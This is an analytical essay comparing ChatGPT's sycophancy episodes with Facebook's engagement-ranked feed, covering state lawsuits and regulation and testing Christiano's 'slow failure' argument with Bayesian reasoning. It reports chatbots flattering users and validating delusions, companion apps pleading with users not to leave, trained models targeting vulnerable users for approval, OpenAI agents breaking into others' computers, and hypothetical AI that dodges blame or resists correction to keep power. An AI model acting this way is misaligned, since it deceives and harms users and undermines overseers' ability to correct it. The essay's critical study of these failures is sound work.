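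OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and defends return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. They often are, but the daily user figure doesn't distinguish people who return for useful help from those who return because they are lonely or believe the chatbot has revealed a secret to them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction. If that was the aim, OpenAI could count time that users spent with ChatGPT instead of other people as growth.

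The memo is good evidence of OpenAI's motives but not of how it then changed the model. A company can gain daily users by adding features or answering questions faster, without any flattery. A friendly personality need not be sycophantic either, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer tone made no significant difference to how right people felt. But Ibrahim and colleagues found, in a 2026 study cited by Li and colleagues, that models trained to be warm were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users expressed sadness. A sycophancy score for each of ChatGPT's personalities would help show whether OpenAI avoided this problem.

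It is also unclear whether OpenAI reached its 5% goal, or what target it set for 2026. The rules for GPT-6 Astra forbid encouraging dependence, but they do not specify how much weight the company gives to daily use when choosing between model versions.

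## Courts and regulators: social media feeds, then chatbots

Social media companies were optimizing for use long before OpenAI set its target for daily users. Engagement metrics shaped what people saw in their feeds, and enough time has passed to measure how long correction took.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook has far more posts than anyone will read, so an algorithm ranks them for each user. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, announced that the ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, over videos and news that people consumed passively. He said the change would be good for users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to the Wall Street Journal in 2021 suggested a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and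 staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

In simplified form, the new algorithm gave each post a score:

score = Σ w_k · P_k

P_k is the predicted probability that the viewer will respond to the post in way k, and w_k is the number of points for that response. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Journal reported that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the score for how closely the people involved were connected.

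In an example with invented probabilities, a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A political insult has a 4% chance each of getting a like, an emoji reaction and a long comment, so it scores 0.04 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.44. The insult ranks well above the photo, although the viewer is less likely to respond to it at all. Under the formula, a furious long comment earns the same 30 points as a kind one.

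Within a year, Facebook was hearing warnings about the change. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, warned a Facebook official that the ranking was rewarding divisive posts. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their own tone, but Facebook's staff also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. According to Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post, data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation.

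Facebook corrected the formula in stages. It cut the angry reaction from five points to four in 2018, and to zero in September 2020. After the last cut, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. In spring 2020 the company also stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on their predicted chance of spreading through long chains of reshares. Staff wanted to extend this to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not do so if it meant a material loss of MSI, so protecting the metric that had caused the problem limited the fix. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook engineering executive, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had teams to deal with it.

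### What experiments on feeds found

Facebook's internal findings concern what people saw. It is harder to show that a feed changed what they believed or how they felt.

The most direct evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what users prefer comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm picked for users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm's picks contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. The algorithm selected posts for engagement, but users did not prefer the political posts it picked.

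The largest experiments on attitudes mostly found no effect. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but they saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes and polarization did not change detectably. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts reduced the political news people saw and their knowledge of the news, again without changing their opinions.

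These null results count against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking polarizes the average adult, but they have limits. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and worked with the academics on the studies, took emergency measures against misinformation around the time of the election. Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that the ordinary ranked feed was therefore unusually free of misinformation during the experiment. The researchers also changed only the participants' feeds. If Polish parties write angrier posts because of the ranking, someone with a chronological feed still reads those posts.

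Piccardi and colleagues (2025) later tested a more precise change to content in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days, they moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw less hostility and colder when they saw more.

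Other researchers have paid people to stop using a platform altogether, which tests the whole product, including messages from friends. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* that four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, going without Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and going without Instagram improved it by about 0.04.

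Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students at American colleges as Facebook reached them at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after it arrived, by a similarly small amount on average. But nearly all of this happened before Facebook had a news feed. Comparing themselves with other students may harm students even without engagement ranking, and changing the algorithm would not remove that harm.

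None of these experiments tested teenagers, who are the subject of most of the litigation. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people.

### The $18 billion settlement and the $942 million award

New Mexico won $942 million from Meta in two court decisions in 2026. On 24 March, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young users and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million for a fund to repair the harm. Meta said it would appeal both decisions.

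Meta would pay at most $18 billion under a settlement with 48 other states, announced on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in California. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* puts the guaranteed payments at $12.7 billion over ten years. The remaining $5.3 billion depends on whether competitors accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Florida refused to join because its attorney general considered the terms too lenient. The deal still needed court approval when Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reported it.

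In the New Mexico ruling, Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He wrote that "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement" and that some of the ways they do this damage teenagers' health. But he refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026), such an order would probably have violated the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He instead ordered other restrictions, including a cap of 90 hours of use a month for minors and a ban on romantic or sexualized exchanges between minors and Meta's AI chatbots.

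The settlement takes the same approach. American users under 18 get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend. The apps will remind them to pause after 15 minutes, hide like counts by default and block most features between midnight and 6 am. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and parents can make it the default, but Meta keeps its personalized recommendations and targeted advertising. Judging by the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed would probably reduce the time teenagers spend on the apps but would not necessarily improve what they see there.

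Section 230 may protect chatbot makers less than it protects Meta, because the makers' own systems generate the chatbots' answers. A court might then be freer to order changes to a chatbot's behavior, though the free-speech objection could remain.

### The federal inquiry and the first chatbot laws

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions included how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The companies must answer, but the orders don't require them to change their products.

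States adopted the first binding rules. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires makers of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking and to tell users regularly that they are not talking to a person.

California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Its main requirements are:

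- The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled.
- Users whom the operator knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.
- The operator must publish and follow a procedure for conversations about suicide, and from July 2027 must report each year on its referrals to crisis services.
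- People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. A second California bill, AB 1064, came closer to banning sycophancy. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain harmful things, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, because he thought such broad restrictions might end up banning the products for minors altogether.

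The surviving requirements are easy to check, but they leave companies free to train chatbots on users' approval. Telling users that they are talking to an AI might not help much, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues felt no less justified when they believed a flattering reply came from an AI.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, naming Sam Altman as a co-defendant. Attorney General James Uthmeier brought ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory drew users "further and further into engagement", that the product is addictive for teenagers, and that OpenAI advertised it to families as safe.

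Florida is asking the court to stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about safety, require parental consent before the company collects data from children under 13, and award damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a Florida court found as many violations as the New Mexico jury did, the maximum penalty would be $750 million.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) calls sycophancy "a designed feature" of GPT-4o. Public evidence about the April 2025 update shows that OpenAI chose to reward approval, but not that it set out to produce flattery. Florida may not need to prove that intent, because a violation counts as wilful under state law if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Comments from testers who said the update felt off would be relevant to that question.

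Causation could be harder to prove. PPC Land lists evidence that includes the four-week ChatGPT trial, which linked heavy use to dependence but could not show that one caused the other. It also mentions an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio means little unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer.

OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people accused in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to Action News Jax. In July it had the case moved to federal court, arguing that the claim about children's data depended on federal law, but a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

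On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction with much broader terms. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), it would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, claiming human attributes for it, or developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also bar OpenAI from letting ChatGPT "solicit engagement from users through conversation prolongation". That last request comes closest to the training objective, though a court would have to distinguish a reply meant to prolong a conversation from a useful follow-up question. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 reported the motion in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

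### The suits of October and November 2026

Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. No court has yet established any of these allegations.

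State attorneys general wrote to AI companies twice in 2025 to demand better protection, and the second letter dealt specifically with sycophantic and delusional outputs. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress. By his count, Congress had received more than 150 bills on the subject and had not held even a committee vote on most of them (HPPR, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026).

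The states seek different remedies because their laws differ. Besides penalties and damages, they want OpenAI to disclose its products' risks and change how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Taking those profits would weaken the incentive to keep vulnerable people talking, but only if a court can work out which users were harmed and how much OpenAI earned from them.

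The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports a demand that reaches far beyond chatbots. The states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. It is unclear whether all eight states make this demand, since TheWrap attributes it only to Arkansas, which also wants a halt to testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. The suits connect the demand with incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers, rather than with flattery. Such an order would be difficult to enforce because there is no agreed test for such alignment. A judge would have to decide what evidence was good enough, and OpenAI would hold most of that evidence.

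OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and that AI policies should apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that, according to the company, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. The average could be this low even if a small group used ChatGPT very heavily. If 95 teenagers in 100 spent five minutes a day and the other five spent 200, the average would be just under 15.

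Two more states followed in November. California sued on the 16th over one of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and wants the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Oregon sued the next day over children's use of ChatGPT. It seeks at least $2.035 billion and accuses OpenAI of designing in "sycophantic responses calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear", according to *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article critical of the suit.

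The table shows what the main measures on chatbot harm require or would require.

| Measure | Disclosures | Safeguards | Money | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Answers to the FTC only | None | None | None |
| New York law | Users are talking to a machine | Suicide procedure | Penalties | None |
| California's SB 243 | Users are talking to a machine | Suicide procedure, protections for minors | Damages to injured users | None |
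| Florida's suit | Risks of ChatGPT | No access for minors, limits on children's data | Penalties, damages | No prolonging of conversations |
| Eight states' suits | Risks of ChatGPT | Changes for young users | Penalties, damages, some profits | Limits on self-improving models, but none on rewarding approval |

### How long correction took

| Stage | Social media feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning to the company | Autumn 2018, from BuzzFeed | March 2025, emails to OpenAI's leaders |
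| First major correction by the company | Spring 2020 | April 2025 |
| States sue | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| First binding rules | August 2023 in the EU, August 2026 in New Mexico (Meta is appealing) | November 2025 in New York |
| Delay from warning to rules | About 5 years in the EU, 8 in the US | About 8 months |

The European rule, part of the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Like the Meta settlement, it gives people an alternative but lets companies keep their usual ranking.

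Regulators moved faster on chatbots partly because they had social media to learn from. The state suits against OpenAI use the same consumer protection and nuisance laws that New Mexico used against Meta.

The difference also depends on when the count starts. OpenAI's staff were already debating emotional manipulation by chatbots in 2021, and counting from then makes the delay about four years, close to the European figure for feeds. The American measures against Meta protect teenagers from compulsive use, but Peretti complained about divisive posts, which no American court has ordered Facebook to stop promoting. In 2019 Facebook's researchers reported that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Counting from that warning, binding protection for American teenagers took about seven years.

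## What the cases share, where they differ, and what that implies

The chatbot episodes can be read as early instances of slow failure (the precursor reading) or as separate mistakes that ordinary correction removes (the tuning-error reading). The table compares the April 2025 update, delusions and emotional dependence on six questions that help distinguish the two readings, with Facebook's 2018 ranking change included as a reference case.

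| Question | April 2025 update | Delusions | Emotional dependence | Facebook's feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did harm rise with a proxy? | Probably. OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up ratings and released the version users preferred, but it has not isolated the effect. | Partly. Agreement fed delusions, but no known proxy explains why safeguards weaken in long conversations. | Unproven. Heavy users fared worse, but nobody randomized use. | Yes for content, since posts that drew anger contained more misinformation. Effects on attitudes were small or undetectable. |
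| Did the proxy hide the harm? | Yes. The A/B test looked good. | Probably. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to leave them with false beliefs. | Partly. Daily-use figures count dependent and satisfied users alike. | Yes. Furious comments counted as meaningful interaction. |
| What revealed it? | Testers' unease, then users' posts | Users' emails, journalists, doctors and lawsuits | Surveys, lawsuits and the protest over GPT-4o | Publishers, political parties and Facebook's own researchers |
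| What did the correction change? | The model version, and later the training | Training, tests and reminders to take breaks | Tests and rules, though OpenAI still had a growth target for daily users in late 2025 | Some weights in the formula, but not the overall metric |
| Who resisted? | Almost nobody | Nobody openly, but rivals put OpenAI under pressure to make ChatGPT warmer again | Attached users, who delayed GPT-4o's removal by six months | Zuckerberg, where a fix would cost too many interactions |
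| Is correction getting harder? | Mixed. GPT-5 flattered less than GPT-4o on one test but withheld more criticism on another. | Not so far. Later models reinforce delusions less often. | Unclear. Most of the tests are OpenAI's own. | No comparable tests |

### Answers that separate the readings

Some of these answers fit both readings. The April A/B test didn't reveal the flattery because it measured approval, which fits the precursor reading, and because nobody had added a test for sycophancy, which fits the tuning-error reading. How the harm came to light also does little to distinguish the two readings, since Christiano predicted that people would catch early failures.

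Rewarding user approval as a proxy very probably contributed to the sycophancy of the April update, but the delusion cases fit less well as early signs of slow AI failure. In replayed conversations, longer histories made delusional replies more common without clearly changing sycophancy, so safeguards might have failed even if the developer had never rewarded approval. That looks like a gap in testing, and it means at least part of the harm is unrelated to slow AI failure.

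The corrections modestly favour the view that these cases are early signs of slow AI failure, because each company removed something harmful but seems to have kept the measure that had encouraged it. Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions but kept the metric that had included them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, but it never said that it had stopped rewarding high user ratings, and two months after GPT-5's release it was aiming for 5% more daily users.

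OpenAI reversed itself twice in 2025, each time within days and in the direction its most vocal users wanted. In April it withdrew a flattering model because users were mocking it, which made ChatGPT less sycophantic. In August it brought back GPT-4o because users missed it, which kept a sycophantic model available. Two decisions are limited evidence, but they suggest that OpenAI acted quickly in April largely because of who was complaining.

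The best evidence for the tuning-error reading is that GPT-5.4, given the same conversations as GPT-4o, produced delusional replies less than a third as often. If correction were already becoming harder, that rate should have stayed level or risen. GPT-5's habit of withholding criticism is some evidence for the precursor reading, since we would expect it if flattery were shifting into forms that developers don't check for. But that result comes from a single study of 200 posts.

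### Arguments for a structural cause

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, calls preference tuning "one of the unsolvable problems facing chatbots". He expects training on mathematics problems to reach a ceiling eventually, because a program can check the answers. Developers have no such check for whether a reply to a lonely person was good, so they have to combine many imperfect signals, and reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever is simplest.

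A single default model also has to serve everyone. A pleasant personality may help one person with programming and keep another talking for too long, and Lambert thinks developers can hardly separate the two effects. He also suggests that the April model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, no setting would have suited all users.

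A permanent trade-off between warmth and candour would not by itself amount to a gradual loss of control, because developers may have to keep making the same choice without it getting any harder. Some improvements may also be simple. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who worked on the over-optimization experiments, as suspecting that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Having other people rate the answers would probably help, but it would not remove the bias, because the raters in the 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues modestly favoured answers that agreed with a user's beliefs.

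Sean Goedecke, who works at a company that builds AI tools, puts more weight on commercial incentives. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, he argues that constant praise is a dark pattern because it keeps people talking. A dark pattern is a design that tricks people into doing something they would rather not do, such as a subscription that is easy to start but takes a phone call to cancel. He thinks users turned against the April model because its flattery was clumsy, and that they would have accepted a subtler version. If he is right, the incentives to produce one would outlast the backlash.

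He also describes how flattery could become self-reinforcing. A chatbot convinces someone that they are a genius, and they publish an essay that readers ignore. Disappointed, they return to the chatbot for comfort.

Some commenters objected that sycophancy can't be a dark pattern because no company intended it. Goedecke replies that an unsubscribe button that breaks by accident traps people just as well, and that the sycophancy is "largely deliberate". His most specific evidence is a social media post by Mikhail Parakhin, whom he describes as an AI insider. Parakhin recalled that users took offence when an early memory feature showed them notes such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". He said his team hid the notes, and that this sensitivity was the reason for the "extreme sycophancy RLHF". If that is accurate, the flattery was deliberate, but this is one person's brief recollection, and OpenAI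 mentioned nothing similar in its explanations of the April update.

Later events support Goedecke only in part. OpenAI came under pressure to restore ChatGPT's warmth, as he would have predicted. But it had first trained GPT-5 to flatter less, so the incentives don't all favor flattery.

In an interview for VentureBeat's *Darkness rising*, Esben Kran, founder of the AI safety company Apart Research, worried that OpenAI, having been caught, might now develop sycophancy "more competently", so that the public would not notice it. He expects advertising and the need to justify enormous valuations to push companies in this direction.

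*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test models from five companies for six kinds of manipulation, including sycophancy and attempts to retain users. VentureBeat reports that GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy "despite" the April update. But the benchmark came out in March, so it must have tested an earlier version of GPT-4o. The result doesn't apply to the April model, though it does show that a score can go out of date when a developer changes a model without changing its name.

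A lack of visible flattery would seem to confirm Kran's prediction, so testing it requires measures of less obvious behaviour, such as comparing a model's assessment of a person's conduct with what it tells that person. Kran also said that nothing was counteracting the pressure toward sycophancy, which is no longer true.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, gives the fullest explanation of why models keep putting approval first. It calls sycophancy "a predictable failure mode". When raters reward affirmation, a model learns to treat comforting people and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing.

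Better outcomes are also hard to train on, because of what engineers call the credit-assignment problem. If a chatbot gives someone 300 pieces of advice over a year and the person ends up regretting leaving a job, it is unclear which replies contributed, if any. A thumbs-up comes immediately and applies to a particular reply. Training therefore tends to rely on the more plentiful signal, and retention goals encourage this. Tests of a single session can also miss harm that accumulates over weeks.

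Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being, with measures such as regret and progress toward goals. Users could ask the chatbot to carry out instructions, think with them or challenge them, and could overrule its objections. This proposal assumes that developers can correct the objective once they decide to, which makes the paper's diagnosis less pessimistic than it sounds. Regret and progress are proxies too, but they are harder to improve through flattery. A bigger weakness is that users have to opt in, and someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret to them is unlikely to choose a mode that challenges them.

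### Arguments for correctable error

OpenAI described the April failure as an engineering problem that its tests had missed. In its longer explanation, it wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use. On this account, the normal way to make progress is to release a model, watch what happens and repair it.

Willison (2025) compared the explanation to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". As with a well-handled outage, it is reassuring that engineers found a plausible cause, restored the service and changed their procedures. But flattery is harder to notice than an outage, and it can go on for months without complaints from the people it affects most.

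Lambert is partly on this side too, because he separates the technique from the episode. He thinks the cause was "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error" that many well-respected people he knows in AI mistook for malice. They believed that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. He notes that the episode lasted about three and a half days, praises OpenAI's response, and finds it impressive that such things don't happen more often.

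He also reports that the people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies don't have user retention "remotely on their radar". This is useful testimony, but it doesn't cover the executives who set targets or choose between finished models. Even if trainers ignore retention, executives can favour a version because it brings users back, as employees say happened with the April update.

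*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes the AI commentator John Pressman, who pointed out that incompetence would be the more comforting explanation. OpenAI could fix carelessness by taking more care, whereas a failure despite every reasonable precaution would suggest that the problem is very hard. Pressman thought outsiders knew too little to say which was true, though he noted the lack of a sycophancy test. That omission, together with OpenAI's decision to override its testers, suggests a good deal of carelessness. This makes the episode more embarrassing for OpenAI but slightly strengthens the view that it was a tuning error.

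*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes an older precedent. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of problems, and later used it to plan his diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a sensible diet.

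Dantzig had a powerful optimizer and a bad proxy, but he came to no harm because the menu it produced was obviously absurd and he could read it before he ate anything. The April model failed in a similar way when it praised ridiculous business plans. A person who asks a chatbot whether they were right in an argument can't spot a bad answer as easily, and in experiments many people described a flattering adviser as objective.

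### The commercial view

A third explanation is commercial and needs no special theory of AI. Companies have long made money from products that please customers in ways that are bad for them. On this view, chatbots flatter people and companion apps plead with users not to leave because both behaviors are profitable.

Two early comments on *What failure looks like* come close to this view, though no one has defended it at length in connection with the chatbot episodes. Tobias Baumann objected that people and organizations already optimize for what is easy to measure. He called such problems "perennial issues" that advanced AI might make better or worse, and saw no reason why a generally intelligent system could not pursue hard-to-measure goals. Donald Hobson did not expect systems that learn by trial and error to be much more powerful, or worse aligned with human interests, than modern capitalism.

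The companion apps fit the commercial view well, since the only one that never sent manipulative farewells in tests belonged to a public benefit corporation. ChatGPT's incentives are less simple. Lambert notes that longer use raises OpenAI's costs, so a customer on a fixed subscription who talks all night may be less profitable than one who asks two questions a day. The company most needs people to keep choosing ChatGPT over its competitors, which gives it a reason to encourage daily visits but much less reason to encourage very long conversations. Advertising would change that, because each extra hour could then bring in revenue.

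Christiano replied to Baumann that much of machine learning is trying many things and doing more of what works, which suits goals with quick, clear results. He conceded that this describes current methods and may not hold for all advanced AI.

Experiments by Williams and colleagues support his reply. The chatbots they trained on simulated ratings learned to single out the few users who would reward harmful advice, although no profit was involved and nobody had told them to look for vulnerable people. A human sales team could adopt the same strategy, but somebody would have to think of it, and colleagues might object. With machine learning, a company can end up with a manipulative strategy that none of its employees chose or knows about. The commercial view explains why companies reward approval and use, but not how training turns that reward into behaviour the company didn't expect.

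### How much a quick fix proves

Invented numbers show why the speed of the April rollback is weak evidence. Suppose someone begins undecided, with a probability of 50% for each reading. They judge that a quick fix had a probability of 0.8 if the update was a tuning error and 0.6 if it was a precursor. The second number is high because Christiano expects people to correct early failures. Bayes' rule then gives

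P(tuning error | quick fix) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The quick fix has moved them only from 50% to 57%.

Now they learn that the company kept its engagement target. They give this a probability of 0.3 under the tuning-error reading, on the assumption that a company that had understood its mistake would probably drop the target, and 0.7 under the precursor reading. If the two observations are independent under each reading, the probabilities multiply:

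P(tuning error | both) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36

The two explanations started out equally likely, so only the evidence separates them. The target's survival is stronger evidence against a tuning error than the quick fix is for one, so a tuning error is now the less likely of the two.

The commercial view weakens this second step. Nearly every consumer business tracks how often people use its product, so OpenAI might well have kept its target even if the flattery had been an accident. If so, 0.3 is much too low, and using 0.65 instead leaves the tuning-error reading about as likely as it was after the quick fix.

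| Observation | Probability if tuning error | Probability if precursor | Resulting probability of tuning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Quick fix, then target kept | 0.3 for the target | 0.7 for the target | 36% |
| The same, if most companies keep such targets anyway | 0.65 for the target | 0.7 for the target | 55% |

Treating the commercial view as a separate rival has a similar effect. Suppose each of the three views starts at one third, and the commercial view gives the quick fix a probability of 0.7 and the surviving target 0.9. The commercial view rises to about 49%, the tuning-error reading falls to 19%, and the precursor reading is almost unchanged at 33%. The surviving target still counts against a pure tuning error, but the commercial view gains the probability that the tuning-error reading loses.

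The rapid fix and the surviving target may also have the same cause, because a company that cares about daily use has a strong reason to remove flattery quickly when users complain about it. How long the target survived is uncertain, since the last one that employees described ran only to the end of 2025.

Repeated fixes could add up to stronger evidence against the precursor reading. Five quick fixes with the same probabilities as the first would raise an even chance that the reading is wrong to about 81%, if each corrected an unrelated fault. Five fixes of the same fault would not add up in this way, because the precursor reading predicts that faults will recur.

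### Would better AI undo the damage?

Even if chatbot flattery really is a case of a proxy going wrong, it may never grow into anything worse. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of AI, argued in a comment on Christiano's essay that a world halfway between control and catastrophe would be unstable. In his view, if people have fairly well-aligned AI, which does roughly what they intend, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage from problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they can no longer reverse such damage, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

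On Shulman's view, the long-run outcome is unlikely to be mild, lasting harm from chatbots. Flattery would be one of the first problems people fixed with better AI, and whether they kept control would depend on something other than flattery.

A commenter called SoerenMind replied that a somewhat aligned system might pursue the wrong goal when people ask it to solve alignment. The plan to use such a system is most plausible if people can check its proposals, but if they can, supervising AI was not that difficult in the first place. The chatbot research supports both sides, since the AI veto that Williams and colleagues tried often reduced the harm but did not reliably prevent it.

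Shulman also assumes that people will want to reverse the damage. In 2020, Facebook's staff knew how to make the feed less harmful without help from advanced AI, but Zuckerberg limited the change to protect the company's metric. Better tools would not have removed that obstacle.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the same essay, expected people to solve the problem by default because AI would make human reasoning stronger. Sycophancy matters most to the slow-failure story here, because people who rely on AI to help them see where society is going wrong need it to tell them things they don't want to hear. An AI adviser that withholds criticism from unhappy users but still seems fair to users would weaken the correction that Shah and Shulman are counting on. In Keough's tests of Gemini, though, a short instruction to put honesty before agreement removed most of the measured sycophancy, so present chatbots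 can be improved.

Another limitation of correction by trial and error is that complaints can teach a system to avoid blame while some of the harm continues, which is close to what Kran fears from chatbots. Hobson imagined an AI system that controls a city's traffic lights and learns from public anger. It would have to cause several crashes that were clearly its fault before it learned to cause only those it could blame on someone else. Hobson was not very worried, because he expected this process to be slow and people to keep the power to switch the system off.

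There may be less time for such corrections than the word "slow" suggests. Christiano wrote in the discussion that the decisive period could look quite brief to an onlooker, because he expects catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before extremely rapid technological change. Clarke describes the resulting dilemma, in which people ignore the warnings if events move too slowly, and the first clear warning comes too late if they move too fast. OpenAI needed days to withdraw a model in 2025 but months to develop tests for emotional reliance and delusions. That was fast enough for chatbots, but it might not be for systems that ran much of the economy.

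### Does slow failure require AI that seeks power?

Another objection is that slow failure is not a separate danger from power-seeking AI. A bad proxy can do permanent damage only if something stops people from replacing it. Society may come to depend on AI, but dependence is tolerable as long as people can find and repair faults. Abolishing social media, for instance, would be very hard, but changing how it ranks posts would be much easier. According to the objection, the only plausible permanent obstacle to repairs is AI that resists them to keep or gain power, which researchers already study as a danger in its own right.

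Christiano largely accepts this. In a later clarification, which a reader posted under his essay, he called the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" a subset or a reframing of misaligned power-seeking. He considers such power-seeking the main way the problem becomes locked in.

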